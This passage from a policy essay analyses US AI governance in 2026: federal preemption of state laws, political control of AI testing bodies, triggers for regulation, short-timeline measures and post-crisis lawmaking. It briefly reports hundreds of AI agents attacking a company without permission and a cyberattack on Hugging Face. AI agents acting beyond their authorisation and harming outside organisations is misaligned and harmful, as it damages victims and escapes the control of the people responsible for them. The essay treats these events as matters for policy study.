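| Moratorium, 2025 (rejected) | Unenforceable for ten years, later five | A new act of Congress, or expiry |
| Executive order, December 2025 | Federal lawsuits against them, and less broadband money for states with "onerous" ones | Any president could revoke it |
| House draft, June 2026 | Overridden for three years | Expiry |
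| Proposed Federal Trade Commission statement, July 2026 | Some treated as invalid where they conflict with federal rules | The commission could withdraw it, or a court reject it |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | No new state duties on developers for risk transparency, audits or incident reports | A new act of Congress |
| FRONTIER Act, November outline | Only weaker state laws give way | A new act of Congress, but states could be stricter meanwhile |

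The June draft would also have written existing federal programmes into law, which made it closer to a trade than the moratorium had been (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*). But Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator from Utah, objected to the three-year freeze because "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). If METR's time horizon doubles every four months, it will double nine times in that period.

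The FRONTIER Act is closer to what Winter and Bullock recommend, because Congress would replace state duties with federal duties of the same kind. The November outline keeps even more options open, though someone would have to decide when a state law counts as stricter.

The White House can also stop a state law without overriding it. In February it sent the Utah Senate a letter calling Fiefia's bill on safety plans and incident reports "unfixable", and the bill then failed there (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

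### Misuse and democratic control

Libertarian critics worry that if officials get new tools, they will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that most of their measures collect information or train people, and give officials little power to abuse. They deliberately left out broader emergency powers. In their view, the Pentagon had already misused powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime to punish Anthropic over a contract dispute. They also suggest that governments should use only AI systems that refuse illegal orders.

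Events since April suggest a different danger. The government brought its testers under closer political control rather than turning them against companies. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that three senior officials from the centre would move to the White House and answer to two of the president's advisers. ABC News cites two former officials who say the staff were asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress inconvenient findings, while others think closeness to the president could bring more money.

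This is a problem for the essay, because White House oversight is one of the safeguards it offers against misuse. A testing body probably needs a legal duty to publish its results and a director whom the president can't easily dismiss. Protecting the director may be hard in the United States. As a reader of Bullock's article pointed out, the Supreme Court ruled in June that the president can dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, long an independent agency, at will.

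Another concern about flexible rules is that voters can remove legislators but not the agency staff who rewrite a definition. Winter and Bullock accept that this is a real drawback and would limit what agencies may decide. They add that an unprepared government might respond to a crisis far less democratically, for example by taking over AI development in secret. A legislature could further reduce the problem by letting an agency change who a law covers, but not what the law requires.

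### Deciding when to use the powers

Winter and Bullock want governments to regulate if it becomes clear that regulation is needed to deal with an "intolerable" risk. They don't say what would make this clear or who would decide. They recommend rules that take effect only when a trigger occurs, but they don't name a trigger.

The summer of 2026 shows why this omission matters. Hundreds of AI agents attacked a company without anyone's permission, and OpenAI confirmed that a model had reached its own Critical threshold for hacking. Two people who fully accept the essay could still disagree about what should follow. One could say the time for substantive rules had come, and the other could reply that nobody was hurt and the companies had paused on their own. If a plan can't settle that disagreement, a government can use the plan to postpone a decision indefinitely.

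Sarma and colleagues are cautious about fixed triggers because policy hardly changed after any single milestone, even as AI systems passed professional examinations and beat benchmarks designed to last for years. Thresholds are hard to specify in advance, and people dispute their significance when a system crosses one. Sarma and colleagues therefore recommend triggers for reassessing a policy, but advise against promising a specific response. However, policy may have changed little partly because nobody had a duty to act when systems reached those milestones.

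A compromise would be to require the government to make a decision without dictating what it decides. After a listed event, such as an AI agent breaking into an outside organisation, a minister might have 60 days to impose a restriction or publish the reasons for not doing so. The list could be crude, since a false alarm would take up only some of officials' time. The rule would not guarantee a good decision, but it would require the minister to justify doing nothing.

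### If it is already too late to prepare

A year earlier, in *Import AI 405*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) listed the policies he had supported because they would help whether powerful AI arrived in 2030 or 2040: independent testing, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies. He called these "no regret" actions, but wrote that they would "almost certainly" not be enough if powerful systems arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

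Short timelines might then justify measures that a government would regret if they proved wrong. Clark's examples were security so strict that it makes researchers' lives miserable, compulsory testing by outsiders before release, and dramatic public warnings about particular misuses. The warnings could give criminals ideas, and people might ignore the next warning if the danger didn't materialise. He didn't say which of these measures he would choose, and his company would have borne much of the cost of the first two.

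Sarma and colleagues sort policies in much the same way. Technical expertise, testing, monitoring and international forums are worth having on any timeline, while aggressive near-term safety requirements make sense only on a short one. They also match the timing to the subject:

- Security policy should respond to what a model demonstrably can do, before it goes on sale, and should assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.
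- Support for research and computing infrastructure should continue steadily whatever the forecasts.
- Help for workers can wait for visible effects on jobs, but governments must build the retraining and unemployment schemes beforehand, which takes years.

Like Clark, they warn that many of these investments would not produce results in time on the shortest credible timelines. They propose starting immediately, with the quickest measures first. That is sensible, but if even those measures are too slow, only a limit on developers would give governments more time.

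A more serious objection to radical optionality is that preparation could displace such limits. Legislators have little time, and after funding a testing institute they may feel they have dealt with AI. Winter and Bullock reply that people who want stricter rules should also support their proposals, since a treaty against frontier AI or a ban on building data centres has no realistic chance of becoming law soon.

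Events since April only partly support this objection. The cyberattack on Hugging Face came 12 weeks after the essay, too soon for a new agency to have hired many people. But the attack caused limited damage, so there is still time to prepare for worse ones, though nobody can say how much.

There is less evidence that preparation displaces limits on developers. Britain funded more testing without restricting developers in the same package, which fits the objection, though a budget would not normally contain such restrictions. In Washington, preparation can hardly have displaced limits, because Congress passed neither and the testing centre shrank. The FRONTIER Act would combine preparation with limits.

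Preparation can also make limits less burdensome. Clark called compulsory testing before release "extremely costly", and in early 2025 few testers had the staff or experience to do it quickly. In July 2026 the British and American institutes finished a joint assessment of Kimi K3 in under two weeks. With testers that fast, a government would regret requiring tests much less if the danger turned out to be small. So a government that expects to need limits soon also has reason to pay for testers now, though it shouldn't wait for them to be perfect before it acts.

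### Laws made in anger

The last objection is that holding off on rules only postpones them until after a disaster, when frightened legislators will write worse ones. Bullock sees this prospect as a reason to prepare. If public demand for regulation surges, he writes, companies may prefer a government that can regulate in a competent, targeted way. Capacity reduces the danger but doesn't remove it, because an expert agency can't stop a legislature from passing a bad law.

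The November exit poll suggests that public demand surged, and Democrats won at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports Senator Ed Markey's joke that his party would need to plant new forests to print all its subpoenas.

The legislation that followed has been calmer. Lori Trahan, the Democrat rewriting the FRONTIER Act, wants to expand incident reports and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help build their successors. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus to write AI bills and assess incidents quickly. Lau and colleagues also mention a business leaders' group that wants the government to be able to halt deployment of catastrophically risky models. Much of this resembles Winter and Bullock's own list.

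The local votes to restrict data centres fit the objection better. Those measures limit construction whatever a data centre is used for, so they are an imprecise way to deal with dangerous models, although many voters may have been thinking about electricity prices. They also weaken the argument from political realism, since limits on data centres proved easier to pass than a federal reporting duty.

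It is too early to conclude that legislators will stay calm. The new Congress has not met yet, and an incident that killed people would be a much harder test than the attack on Hugging Face. Draft bills and testing methods prepared beforehand would then matter a great deal, because legislators in a hurry tend to use what already exists.
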